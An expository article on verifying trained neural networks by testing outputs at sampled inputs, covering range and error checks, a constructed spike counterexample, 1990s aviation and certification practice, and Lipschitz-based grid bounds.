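# Checking neural network outputs at sampled input points: range checks, property checks and their limits

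## What a check at sampled points is

In a check at sampled points, an engineer runs a neural network on a chosen set of inputs and tests whether each output meets a stated requirement. The requirement can be as simple as a pair of limits, such as that a fuel gauge should never show less than zero or more than the tank holds. The inputs may come from recorded data, a regular grid or a random draw. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of proof methods, describes this as the traditional way to validate a network. It takes little computation, works on networks of any size or design and finds real faults, but it leaves nearly all possible inputs untested.

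### The network as a fixed function

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each result. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, layer i computes z_i = σ_i(W_i·z_{i−1} + b_i), where W_i holds the weights, b_i holds the biases, and σ_i is the activation function. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, relu(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Together, the layers form a single function, y = f(x), from the network's input x to its output y.

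Training sets a network's weights, usually through many small corrections computed from example data. After training, the weights are fixed, so the same input always gives the same output. In the 1999 patent application *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, which uses aircraft fuel gauging as its main example, Zakrzewski based the entire case for certifying networks on this determinism. Zakrzewski argued that networks had a reputation for erratic behaviour because people confused the training process with the finished product. A trained feedforward network (one whose numbers flow from input to output without loops) is as deterministic as a look-up table, and an engineer can examine it without knowing anything about its training. If the network passes or fails a check at a given input, it will therefore always give the same result at that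 input.

The *input domain* is the full set of inputs for which the network should behave correctly. In engineering it is often a box, D = {x : a_i ≤ x_i ≤ b_i for every i}, where a_i and b_i are the lower and upper limits of input x_i. For a fuel tank, the inputs might be two attitude angles of the aircraft, the height of the fuel surface and the fuel temperature. Zakrzewski handled readings outside the box by clipping, as look-up table software already did. The program moves such a reading to a nearby point inside the box before the network receives it.

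No simple box of input ranges defines which photographs to check. Goodfellow and Papernot, in their 2017 blog post *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, treat the choice of inputs as separate from how to check them. An engineer may care only about inputs that occur naturally, or also about unusual ones that an attacker constructs. The same choice arises with ordinary software, and they point out that compilers have undefined behaviour on some inputs.

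A *test point* is one input on which the engineer runs the network and checks the output. The symbols t_1, …, t_m denote a set of m test points.

### Range checks, error checks and other properties

The simplest requirement is the *range check*, M_lo ≤ f(x) ≤ M_up, where M_lo and M_up are fixed limits (Zakrzewski's notation). It doesn't require knowing the correct output, which makes it easy to apply but also rather weak. For example, if the limits for a fuel gauge are empty and full, a gauge stuck at half full always passes.

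An *error check* compares the output with a trusted reference value φ(x): |f(x) − φ(x)| ≤ e, where e is the largest error the engineer will tolerate. For example, you could check a kitchen scale by putting a one-kilogram weight on it and accepting any reading within five grams. In the patent, the reference was a look-up table, and the network was a compact replacement for it. Any faults in the reference also affect the check. Zakrzewski conceded that if the simulation model behind the reference values is wrong, a network that estimates fuel from noisy sensors will be wrong too, and the check will not reveal it.

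Both are special cases of a *property*, which is any true-or-false condition on the output, or on the input and output together. Two other properties are common. *Monotonicity* means that a larger input never produces a smaller output, so f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′. For example, a taxi fare should not fall as the distance grows. Each test of monotonicity compares two inputs, so it takes two runs of the network.

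The other applies to classifiers, which compute a score for each class and report the class with the highest score. It requires that class(x′) = class(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ d, where the double bars stand for some measure of distance. For example, a network should still classify a picture of a green traffic light as green after a little noise is added. This requirement is called *local robustness*, and networks can violate it badly. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) shows a traffic-light picture in which changing one pixel made a state-of-the-art network report red instead of green.

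Liu and colleagues write such requirements in the form "if x is in a set X, then f(x) is in a set Y". For a range check, X is the whole input domain and Y is the interval from M_lo to M_up. For local robustness, X is the set of inputs within distance d of one given input, and Y is the set of score lists in which the original class has the highest score. An error check needs a slightly more general form, because the permitted output changes with the input.

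Each test also needs a way to decide between pass and fail, which software testers call a test oracle. For a range check, the oracle compares the output with the lower and upper limits. Judging whether a photograph is labelled correctly ultimately takes a person, but nobody can label millions of altered pictures by hand. Testers therefore commonly assume that a picture very close to a correctly labelled one should have the same label, and Huang and colleagues base their oracle for local robustness on that assumption.

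### Passing the tests and holding everywhere

After a test run without failures, an engineer can claim that the property holds at t_1, …, t_m (the *tested-points claim*). The user of a fuel gauge wants the property to hold at every x in D (the *whole-domain claim*). The *failure set* is the set of all inputs in D, tested or not, at which the property is false. The tested-points claim means that no test point lies in the failure set, while the whole-domain claim means that the failure set is empty.

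One failure refutes the claim about the whole domain. A pass shows much less, although it can cover more than the sampled point. A relu network is continuous, meaning its output never jumps, so if the output at some point lies strictly inside the limits, it also stays inside them for all inputs close enough to that point. But running the network at the point doesn't show how far this safe neighbourhood extends, which could be half the domain or a billionth of it.

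Goodfellow and Papernot point out that testing gives a lower bound on the number of inputs that cause failure, whereas a security guarantee needs an upper bound. A tester who finds n such inputs knows that at least n exist, but an engineer would like to be reasonably confident that at most n exist. If every test passes, the lower bound is zero, which holds for any network. Goodfellow and Papernot make a corresponding distinction between *testing*, which means running a system under several conditions and watching for defects, and *verification*, which means giving convincing reasons to believe that it will behave properly across a wide variety of situations, including untested ones.

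The argument predates its use for neural networks by decades. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit in his university's new computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. A tester who treats the multiplier as a black box can therefore only try a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical multiplications. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...".

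### The example network

A network with one input and three hidden units makes the gap between the two claims concrete. Its input domain is the interval [0, 1], its required range is [−1, 1], and its formula is

f(x) = 1000·relu(x − 0.52) − 2000·relu(x − 0.525) + 1000·relu(x − 0.53).

We call this the example network. Up to x = 0.52, all three relu terms are zero, and so is the output. Beyond 0.52, the term with weight 1000 becomes positive and the output rises, reaching 1000 × 0.005 = 5 at x = 0.525. The term with weight −2000 then reverses the slope, and the output falls back to zero at 0.53. Beyond 0.53, the last term cancels the remaining slope, so the output stays at zero up to x = 1. The graph is a flat line with one narrow spike, and the output exceeds the upper limit of 1 exactly when x lies between 0.521 and 0.529. This interval is the failure set, and it takes up 0.8 per cent of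 the domain.

A range check on a grid with step 0.05 evaluates the network at 21 points from 0 to 1. The spike lies between the neighbouring grid points 0.50 and 0.55, so all 21 outputs are zero. Zero is the middle of the permitted range, so the network passes with the largest possible margin. It also passes an error check against the reference φ(x) = 0, however small the tolerance. A monotonicity check on neighbouring grid points passes too, although the output drops from 5 to 0 between 0.525 and 0.53.

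An engineer might refine the grid. With a step of 0.01 there are 101 points, and the network passes again because 0.52 and 0.53 fall exactly at the edges of the spike, where the output is still zero. With a step of 0.005 there are 201 points, including 0.525, which exposes the fault. This result depends on the width and position of this particular spike, so the engineer could not have known in advance that 201 points would be enough when 101 were not.

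### A bump for any finite set of test points

The same thing can happen with any network and any finite set of test points. Take a network g with n inputs that has passed a range check at t_1, …, t_m, and pick a point c in the domain that is not one of them. Then form the function

b(x) = relu(h − K·Σ|x_i − c_i|),

where the sum runs over the n inputs. This is a bump with its peak at c. Its height there is h, and it is zero wherever the summed distance from c is h/K or more. The rest is a matter of choosing the two constants:

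1. Choose h larger than M_up − g(c), so that g(c) + h exceeds the upper limit.
2. Find the smallest summed distance r between c and any test point. Since there are finitely many test points and c is not among them, r is greater than zero.
3. Set K = h/r. The bump is now zero at every test point.

The function g + b agrees with g at every test point and breaks the upper limit at c. It is also a relu network. Because |t| = relu(t) + relu(−t), one hidden layer with 2n units can compute all the absolute values, and one unit in a second hidden layer computes the bump. These units sit alongside those of g, and the output layer adds the results. Subtracting a bump instead of adding one breaks the lower limit. The example network is the case with one input, g = 0, c = 0.525, h = 5 and K = 1000.

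A single hidden layer was enough to make a bump with one input, but a relu network with two or more inputs and only one hidden layer cannot be zero everywhere outside a bounded region unless it is zero throughout. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, cite this fact as their reason for studying networks with at least two hidden layers, and they build bumps of a closely related shape.

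The construction shows that g and g + b produce identical test results, so an engineer cannot tell from those results alone which of the two is being tested. Adding more test points does not remove this ambiguity, because some bump will avoid every point in the larger set too. The construction does not show that g has a hidden bump.

With one input, enough test points leave room only for a narrow, steep bump, which training is unlikely to produce. With many inputs, a much wider and gentler bump can fit between the test points. Suppose a network has ten inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and an engineer tests it at a million points. Dividing each axis into quarters splits the domain into 4^10 = 1,048,576 cells, so at least 48,576 cells contain no test point, though each spans a quarter of the domain along every axis. The centre of such a cell is 1/8 from its walls, so a bump of height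 5 fits inside with K = 40, compared with K = 1000 in the example network.

Berner and colleagues turned this packing argument into a theorem about learning. It gives a lower bound on the number of samples any method needs to reconstruct an unknown relu network to a given accuracy at every input point, when the method knows the layer sizes and a limit on the size of the weights. For 15 inputs, seven layers of width at most 45, weights no larger than 2 and an accuracy of 1/1024, the bound exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. It holds even if the method chooses each new sample based on all earlier outputs. If a small average error is enough, the required number of samples grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. Reconstructing a network is a larger task than checking one property of it, but the proof relies on the same obstacle: if every sampled output is zero, the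 samples cannot distinguish the zero function from one with a bump between them.

This is worst-case reasoning, and a fair objection is that nobody trains a network like the example network. Experiments in the same paper partly answer this objection. In one, a network learned a wavy function of one variable from 1,000 random samples. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, about 68 times as big. In another, the researchers drew the weights of "teacher" networks at random and trained "student" networks to copy them from samples. For the hardest of 40 teachers, with 100 samples, the student's largest error was roughly eleven times its average error because the teacher had spikes that fell between the samples. Such spikes therefore do occur in networks that nobody designed as counterexamples. Berner and colleagues leave open whether these bad cases are typical, and their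 theorems cover only ReLU networks.

### When a finite number of points is enough

Passing at every test point proves the claim for the whole domain only when the test points are the whole domain. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) achieves this for networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The networks use five measurements: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. A rounding step in front of the network replaces each measurement with the nearest value on a short list, with 32 values for the distance, 41 for each angle and 4 for each speed. That leaves 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 possible inputs. Running the smaller of the two networks on all of them took 0.384 seconds, and running the larger took 0.866 seconds.

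One of the properties is that a nearby intruder in a certain position must trigger the advice "strong left" even if the previous advice was "weak right". Only 60 of the rounded inputs meet this condition, so 60 runs are enough to prove whether the property holds for the network together with its rounding step. Rounding every input to the nearest multiple of 0.05 would likewise fix the example network, because only the 21 grid points would ever reach f. The spike would still be in the formula, but no input could trigger it. Rounding makes the response coarser, which Jia and Rinard consider acceptable for collision avoidance because earlier simulations with nearest-value look-up gave effective advice.

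Strictly speaking, every network on a digital computer has a finite domain, because the machine stores each input in a fixed number of bits. The common 32-bit format has about 1.07 billion numbers between 0 and 1, so an engineer could test the one-input example network on all of them. A network with two inputs has more than 10^18 possible pairs. Testing them all would take some 16,000 years at the speed of Jia and Rinard's smaller network, roughly two million inputs a second. Exhaustive testing is therefore as impractical here as it was for Dijkstra's multiplier.

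When the domain is too large to test every point, conclusions about the untested points require more than the test results. One option is to use knowledge of how f behaves between the tested points. Berner and colleagues give the example of a polynomial in one variable of degree less than m, which is determined by its values at m points. Networks are not determined this way, but a limit on the weights limits how fast the output can change. With such a limit, a fine enough grid yields bounds on the output between grid points, though the number of grid points needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Alternatively, the engineer can accept a probability instead of certainty, by drawing the test points at random and using the number of passes to state how likely a failure could still be.

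The remaining option is to reason from the network's weights. In *Structured programming*, a working document from August 1969, Dijkstra argued that a proof of a program's correctness should depend only on the program's text. The nearest thing to a program text in a trained network is its list of weights. Aviation engineers worked on bounds between grid points from 1999 and on probabilities for random points from 2003. Proofs from the weights followed in 2010.

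## Test sets and output limits in the 1990s

In the 1990s, engineers who wanted to use a neural network in a safety-related system had no methods designed for checking one. Instead, they measured its error on data kept out of training, compared it with a trusted model, tried extreme inputs, and added limits that applied while the system ran. Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, expected customers to bring it such systems and asked Aston University for a way to assess them. According to Paven (1996), *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, the commercial reasons were that assessing networks was a potential new market and that the company could be liable if a system it had certified failed under the conditions on the certificate. The Neural Computing Research Group's web page about the three-year project, *Validation and Verification of Neural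 Network Systems*, also lists AEA Technology, British Aerospace and the British research council EPSRC as backers.

### Held-out data

A network with many weights can overfit, meaning that it fits the noise in its training data, and its error on new data rises even as its error on the training data keeps falling. Paven therefore asked developers to split their data into three separate sets. They fit the weights on the training set, use the validation set to choose among candidate networks, and check the chosen network on the test set. The validation set cannot serve for the final check because the network was chosen for its score on that set, and the best of several scores is partly luck. The test set gives a fairer estimate because it played no part in the choice.

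The test set also has to contain the inputs that occur in operation, in the same proportions. Where it doesn't, Paven suggested weighting the error at each test point t_j by p_op(t_j)/p_test(t_j), the density of inputs in operation divided by their density in the test set. Suppose a ship's engine spends 90 per cent of its time cruising and the rest manoeuvring, but only half of the test points come from cruising. If the error is 1 per cent when cruising and 6 per cent when manoeuvring, the plain average is 3.5 per cent and the weighted average is 1.5 per cent. The weighted average is a better forecast of average performance, but it gives little weight to rare conditions, which may be the dangerous ones. Weighting also doesn't help in regions without test points.

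When measurements are taken over time, neighbouring readings tend to be alike, so a random split puts near-copies of the training data into the test set. Paven preferred to divide such measurements into three continuous stretches.

### The Aston guidelines

The Aston project covered multi-layer perceptrons, the layered design described in the first section, and radial basis function networks, which add up many functions that each respond mainly to inputs near their own centre. Paven estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of applications in process modelling and control fell within this scope. The project left out networks with feedback loops, networks that acted as controllers themselves, and networks that kept learning after installation, because each raised questions that nobody had yet answered.

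Nabney, Paven and colleagues describe the resulting guidelines in *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*. Assessors check both how a team developed the network and whether the finished network passes its tests, because neither check is sufficient alone. The data counts as part of the program, so developers must keep it under the same control as other project documents. They must also record the random seeds used in training so that others can repeat the experiments. In operation, the system should check how dense the training data is around each new input and flag unfamiliar inputs, because data constrains a network's behaviour only where there is plenty of it. Nabney and colleagues also recommend error bars, which give a range of likely values around each output.

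The team tried the guidelines on two applications. One was Questar, a commercial sleep monitor that used brain-wave recordings to score a patient's wakefulness every second. Its developers had compared it with manual analyses on 7,200 test samples and had also run clinical trials. The assessors called this testing commendably thorough, but they found that the developers had set performance targets only at the end of the project and that the error bars were unreliable on new data. The other application, still at an early stage, was a network meant to replace interpolation in the look-up tables that control a car engine's ignition and fuel injection. Its developers had not checked their assumption that the noise took a standard form.

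Nabney and colleagues concluded from these cases that careful development and testing could make checks on networks about as effective as checks on conventional software, for which formal proof was also generally impractical. Two cases are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially since one was only a feasibility study by Aston itself and neither specification included numerical targets.

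Fischer (1997), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, went further and tried to turn error bars into a failure probability. The example was a network that watches for a dangerous condition. It fails when the true value t lies beyond a danger limit t_fail while the whole error bar lies on the safe side. Fischer proposed to calculate

P(failure) = ∫ P(t > t_fail | x) p(x) dx,

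where p(x) is the density of inputs in operation and the error bars supply P(t > t_fail | x), the chance that the true value is beyond the limit at input x. A computer can estimate the integral by averaging over many random inputs. An assessor could then compare the result with the safety integrity levels in use at the time, each of which allowed a certain probability of failure on demand.

Fischer considered this figure better founded than the usual estimates for conventional software. But its reliability depends on the accuracy of the error bars and the model of input density, and the sleep monitor's error bars had already failed on new data. Fischer also acknowledged that every available method of computing error bars assumed perfect training data, and relied on developers to fix any faults in the data beforehand.

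### Limits enforced while the system runs

An engineer can also place a limit between the network and the rest of the system:

ŷ = min(M_up, max(M_lo, f(x))).

The system receives a value ŷ, which is M_up if the network's output f(x) is above M_up, M_lo if f(x) is below M_lo, and f(x) otherwise. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman (2002) call this clipping in their NASA guide, *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, and suggest it for outputs outside the acceptable range. As long as the network returns a number, ŷ lies between the limits for every input, tested or not. The proof doesn't depend on the weights, so it also holds for an untrained network.

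An output within the limits can still be wrong. Clipping the example network to [−1, 1] cuts the top off its spike, so the range check holds on the whole domain. But the correct value at the spike is 0, and the system still receives 1 for every x between 0.521 and 0.529. With a tolerance of 0.1, the error check fails between 0.5201 and 0.5299, whether or not the output is clipped. Clipping does reduce the worst errors if the correct value lies within the limits, because moving an out-of-range output to the nearest limit then always brings it closer to the correct value.

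The sleep monitor had this problem in practice. Its scores ran from −1 to 1, and Nabney and colleagues report that it tended to classify unfamiliar data as wakefulness. An output limit would miss this error because the score is still in range. Flagging unfamiliar inputs might have caught it, but the monitor did not flag them. Flagging would not help with the example network, where the spike can occur in a region with plenty of data.

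Limits on inputs, which Zakrzewski's patent application also used, can make a network compute its answer for values other than the real ones. Mackall and colleagues give a sample specification for a network flown on a modified F-15 research aircraft. The software limited the speed passed to the network to between Mach 0.2 and 1.6, and the altitude to between 5,000 and 50,000 feet. At Mach 1.8, the network would therefore have computed its answer for Mach 1.6. Mackall and colleagues warn that a badly chosen altitude limit can be dangerous if an aircraft has to operate below sea level, as in Death Valley.

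The F-15 engineers also narrowed the input domain because some networks had large errors or became too big. They capped the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, at 20 degrees in most conditions and at 14 degrees when the aircraft flew fast and low. Leaving out the difficult region lowers the measured error, but it is reasonable only if the aircraft stays out of that region or can cope with the capped value.

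### NASA's tests for a flight-control network

The F-15 network belonged to a system meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. It supplied stability coefficients, numbers that describe how the forces on the aircraft change with its angle, speed and control surfaces. A second network would learn corrections during flight, but the guide deals mainly with the first, whose weights were fixed before take-off. The engineers divided the task into small parts, each with three to five inputs and between about 500 and 100,000 training records.

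The sample specification required tests on separate data covering the full range of every input, with a maximum error of 15 per cent and an average error below 5 per cent. Elsewhere it applied the 5 per cent limit to the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight. The example network passes if the limit applies to its average error but fails if it applies to its root-mean-square error, since over the whole domain these are 1.25 per cent and 14 per cent of the width of its permitted range. Its maximum error is 250 per cent, but engineers would see that only if a test point landed on the spike.

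The guide prints a sample of the training and test data, in which the test points lie halfway between the training points. For one coefficient, the training values are 0.000371 at a sideslip of 2 degrees and 0.00093 at 5 degrees. The test value at 3.5 degrees is 0.00065, almost exactly their average. Such a test can reveal a network whose output swings wildly between training points, but it can't show whether the real aircraft's coefficient varies linearly between them, because the reference values appear to be interpolated from the same table.

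A small error can also be misleading when the correct outputs are small. Mackall and colleagues describe a network whose training stopped after only 100 rounds and was reported as successful. The correct outputs were so close to zero that even a poor network met the built-in error threshold.

Besides the test set, the guide recommends listing the outputs and comparing them with the valid range for each coefficient. It also recommends sensitivity analysis, which measures how sharply the output changes near a point and can expose unexpected jumps between training points. If the output changes slowly near a point, engineers can rely on a correct result there for some distance around it, provided that the network makes no abrupt change nearby. That assumption is the weak step in the reasoning, and the aviation grid method of the same years was meant to replace it with a calculated bound.

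Engineers were also expected to test extreme inputs and to examine the entire boundary of the domain, or a sufficient sample of it, rather than only corners and midpoints. The boundary is large when there are several inputs. For example, a grid with ten values for each of five inputs has 100,000 points, of which 67,232 lie on the boundary.

Other tests treated the network as part of the aircraft. The specification called for disturbing all eight inputs in small steps at two flight conditions, for example shifting the angle of attack by up to 2 degrees either way in quarter-degree steps. It also called for simulating sensor failures, and for doubling or halving three of the main coefficients to see whether the aircraft still handled acceptably. Doubling or halving the coefficients makes the accuracy requirement easier to judge, because if the aircraft flies well with a coefficient doubled,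 a 15 per cent error in it matters little, at least at the flight conditions tested.

### Where software standards fitted poorly

Mackall and colleagues kept NASA's existing software standards but found that every stage of development needed additions for networks. A conventional team can write down what a program should do and then design it, but a network team also has to specify the training data, the learning method and the acceptable error, and usually finds the right number of units by trial. Graphs were an excellent way to check a network, but typical tools for tracking requirements could not number them or store them as evidence.

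Testing the program code also missed the most important part, which was what the network had learned. A standard method is to run every path through a program at least once. But a feedforward network performs largely the same instructions for every input, so a few runs can cover the code while leaving most of the network's behaviour untested. Nabney and colleagues compared the general network software to a compiler and the trained weights to the machine code it produces. By that comparison, testing the software does not test the weights.

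According to the guide's appendix on numerical problems, no standard methods existed for checking networks, even those with fixed weights. *Guidance for the verification and validation of neural networks* (Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, 2007) later supplemented the general IEEE standard for software verification, prompted by NASA's needs.

### Can tests carry a safety argument?

Safety engineers present their evidence in a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British defence standard 00-55 called for this argument to draw on both analysis and testing. In 2003, Kurd and Kelly objected in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* that work on networks relied almost entirely on testing. A low error on a test set is evidence of good average performance, but a safety case has to identify particular hazards and show that the design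 controls them. An engineer who cannot say what function the weights compute cannot search that function for hazards. Kurd and Kelly knew the Aston work and granted that error bars might help with uncertain outputs, but they still considered the network a black box.

They proposed four criteria:

- The network computes the intended function, or a part of it for which engineers can identify and control all hazards.
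- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, and further learning does not spoil what it already does correctly.
- It tolerates faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside the specified set.
- It produces no hazardous outputs, whatever the input.

For the last criterion, Kurd and Kelly suggested output monitors or bounds. They counted as hazardous any output outside a specified set or outside the target function. A fixed limit can keep outputs within the specified set, but an output within that set can still depart from the target function. For the first criterion, they ruled out evidence from inputs and outputs alone, including sensitivity analysis, and asked for methods that explain a network from its individual units and weights. They did not show that any existing network met the criteria. Darrah, Taylor and Skias (2004), in *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, tried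 one such explanatory method, extracting readable rules from an adaptive flight-control network to see whether they could support its verification.

Nabney and colleagues had seen the statistical nature of the evidence as a possible advantage, since safety cases typically set limits on the probability of failure. The two positions are closer than they look. A failure probability can support a safety case if the test inputs represent actual use and there are enough of them for the required limit, but it doesn't show which input will cause the failure, or why.

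Many uses did not require that much. In *Verification and validation of neural networks*, Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003) judged ordinary training and testing adequate for accepting a network "in most instances", but insufficient for complex safety-critical and mission-critical systems, such as adaptive flight controllers and reactor controllers. Kurd and Kelly observed that networks in safety-related fields usually had only advisory roles, because nobody had produced a convincing argument for giving them greater ones. For example, clinicians used the sleep monitor as a diagnostic aid, so its score was not the only basis for a decision. Relying on a test set is also easier to justify when a network has few inputs, because a given number of records then covers the domain more densely.

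## Grids of test points with bounds in between, 1999–2002

An aircraft fuel gauge has few inputs, so an engineer can cover its whole domain with an even grid of test points. Radoslaw Zakrzewski, who worked on fuel and utility systems at the aerospace company Goodrich, patented a method that combines the network's outputs at the grid points with a limit on how fast the output can change, computed from the network's weights. Together they give bounds that hold at every input in the domain, including the untested ones.

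### A network in place of a table

Aircraft software traditionally used look-up tables for quantities that depend on the shape of a fuel tank, such as the amount of fuel below a surface of a given height and tilt. A table stores the answer at regularly spaced inputs. For an input in between, the program averages the values at the corners of the cell that contains it, giving nearer corners more weight.

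The drawback of a table is its size. With 21 values for each of five inputs, a table has 21^5 = 4,084,101 entries. A network with n inputs and one hidden layer of p units needs only np + 2p + 1 numbers, which is 141 for five inputs and 20 units.

Zakrzewski argued that a regulator that can certify a table should be able to certify a trained network too, because both are deterministic. The patent notes, though, that an engineer can read the limits of a table's output directly from its entries but can't read a network's largest output from its weights. The table's limits are visible because an interpolated value always lies between the lowest and highest corner values.

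Some limits on a network's output can be calculated without testing. The hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped activation function, stays between −1 and 1, so the output of a network built from such units can't differ from its output bias by more than the sum of the absolute output weights. But these limits cover every possible input and may be much wider than the range a fuel gauge should have. The grid was meant to produce tighter limits for the inputs that matter.

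Zakrzewski excluded networks that keep learning in flight, because they can give two different outputs for the same input. For networks with fixed weights, his patent does not consider the training process, whereas the Aston guidelines called for assessors to examine it. Much of this difference comes from the available reference values. Aston's developers often had only measured data and could not look up the correct output between two records, so it mattered how they had collected and divided the data. Zakrzewski assumed that a trusted table or simulation could supply the correct output at any input, so an engineer could check the network against it and would have little need to know how the network was trained.

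### Bounds for each cell

The method depends on a *Lipschitz constant*, a number K such that

|f(v) − f(z)| ≤ K·‖v − z‖

for any two inputs v and z, where the double bars stand for straight-line distance. It works like a speed limit. If a car passes a checkpoint at noon and never exceeds 100 kilometres an hour, it must be within 50 kilometres of the checkpoint at half past twelve, even if nobody sees it.

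For a range check, the procedure has six steps:

1. Set a lower and an upper limit for each input. These define the box-shaped domain.
2. Divide the range of each input x_i into equal intervals of length Δ_i, which splits the box into cells. With two inputs divided into four and three intervals, there are 12 cells and 20 grid points.
3. Run the network at every grid point.
4. Compute K from the weights.
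5. For each cell, take the mean ȳ of the outputs at its 2^n corners. Within the cell, the output must lie between ȳ − K·D_max and ȳ + K·D_max.
6. Take the lowest of the lower bounds and the highest of the upper bounds over all cells. These are M_lo and M_up for the whole domain.

(One formula in the patent's published text has a minimum where the upper bound needs a maximum. The claims have it right.)

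D_max is the largest possible average distance from a point in the cell to the cell's corners:

D_max = (1/2^n)·Σ √(j_1·Δ_1² + … + j_n·Δ_n²),

where the sum runs over all 2^n ways of setting each j_i to 0 or 1. The bound in step 5 follows from the definition of K. Each corner c gives an inequality f(x) ≤ f(c) + K·‖x − c‖, and averaging these over all corners gives f(x) ≤ ȳ + K·(average distance from x to the corners). The average distance is a convex function of x, so it is largest at a corner of the cell, and by symmetry it is the same at every corner. That largest value is D_max. The lower bound follows in the same way.

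If a cell with two inputs has sides of 0.1 and the network gives 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 at the corners, the mean is 3.15 and D_max is (0 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1414)/4 = 0.0854. If K = 4, the output stays between 2.81 and 3.49 throughout the cell.

With one input, each reading is the tip of a cone that opens sideways at slopes K and −K, and the graph of f has to lie inside the cones from both ends of the interval. The highest point of their overlap is exactly ȳ + K·Δ/2, the bound in step 5. With more inputs, averaging makes the bound somewhat looser. In a square cell, no point is further than 0.71 side lengths from its nearest corner, but D_max is 0.85 side lengths. If all four readings are equal, the margin is therefore about a fifth wider than the one given by the overlap of the cones. The wider margin is still valid and takes less work to compute than the overlap.

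If the margin K·D_max is too wide, the engineer chooses a finer grid and repeats the procedure, reusing the outputs already computed. The patent describes the software as verified if the bounds "can be determined", but the procedure produces bounds for any network of this kind. To be useful, verification must also show that the bounds lie within the limits set for the fuel gauge.

### A slope limit from the weights

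For a network with one hidden layer, let w_k be the list of input weights of hidden unit k, and v_k the weight that connects this unit to the output. Zakrzewski's most useful formula for the Lipschitz constant is

K = s·Σ_k |v_k|·‖w_k‖,

where s is the steepest slope of the activation function. It is 1 for the hyperbolic tangent and 1/4 for the logistic function, another S-shaped curve. To see why the formula works, move the input by a distance d. The weighted sum that enters unit k changes by at most d·‖w_k‖, the unit's own output changes by at most s times as much, and the contribution to the network's output changes by at most |v_k| times that. Adding up the contributions of all units gives K·d.

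The patent also has a formula that multiplies the sizes of the two weight matrices. Its exact version requires the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which software usually finds by an iterative calculation. Zakrzewski was concerned that a regulator might want the eigenvalue routine certified as well, and offered a cruder version that needs only elementary arithmetic. This version can overestimate the size of the hidden weight matrix by a factor of up to √p. All these formulas give valid limits, so an engineer can compute them all and keep the smallest result.

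A slope limit below h/r rules out a hidden bump of height h at a distance r from the nearest test point. The construction in the first section relied on there being no such limit.

For this purpose, K has to come from the weights, because an estimate based on the steepest slope between neighbouring test points can be too low. On the 21-point grid from the first section, every output of the example network is zero, so the estimated slope is also zero, even though the network has a spike between grid points. Researchers later did estimate Lipschitz constants from samples for larger networks.

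The bounds also assume exact arithmetic. Zakrzewski acknowledged that certification would have to deal with rounding errors, but did not expect them to be a major issue because the calculations are mostly additions and multiplications with matrices of moderate size.

### The example network with a slope limit

The example network is steepest on the two sides of its spike, where the slope is 1000 or −1000, so K = 1000. Between two zero readings a step h apart, the output could reach K·h/2. For the grids used earlier, this gives:

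| Step | Grid points | All readings zero? | Highest output possible between two zero readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 21 | yes | 25 |
| 0.01 | 101 | yes | 5 |
| 0.005 | 201 | no, 5 at x = 0.525 | 2.5 |
| 0.002 | 501 | no, up to 4 | 1 |

With a step of 0.05, the plain range check passed, but this method guarantees only that the output lies between −25 and 25. That bound is too wide to show that the output stays within the required range of [−1, 1]. The engineer learns that the grid is too coarse, which the plain check could not reveal.

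At a step of 0.01, the method gives an upper bound of 5. No tighter bound is possible from these readings and this K, because the spike in the example network is exactly 5 high.

To certify a limit of 1 when every reading is zero, the engineer needs K·h/2 ≤ 1, and therefore a step of at most 0.002. On that grid, the network returns 2 at x = 0.522 and fails. If K is valid, the bounds contain every value the network can produce, so a network that breaks the limit somewhere can never receive a certificate. If the test points miss the violation, the result is inconclusive and the engineer has to refine the grid.

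These calculations assume that the engineer knows the true K. The formula based on the weights gives 1000 + 2000 + 1000 = 4000, taking s = 1 for relu units. It adds the sizes of the output weights, even though the second unit's negative weight partly cancels the others. With K = 4000, certifying the limit would take a step of 0.0005, or 2,001 points. A flat network with the same K would need the same number of points to pass.

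As a partial remedy, Zakrzewski proposed computing a separate constant for each cell. In a small cell, most units do not reach their steepest slope, so their share of the sum shrinks. For the example network, this works well to the left of the spike, where all three units are off, so the local constant is zero and any step is small enough. To the right of the spike, all three units are on and the formula gives 4000 again, although the output is just as flat.

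### Bounding the error between grid points

A range check doesn't show whether the network agrees with the table. *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (Zakrzewski, 2001) outlines a way to bound the error e(x) = f(x) − φ(x), where f is the network and φ is the table. The method evaluates the error on a uniform grid, then uses the maximal growth rates of both functions to bound it between grid points. If K_f and K_φ are Lipschitz constants for the network and the table, the error can't change faster than K_f + K_φ.

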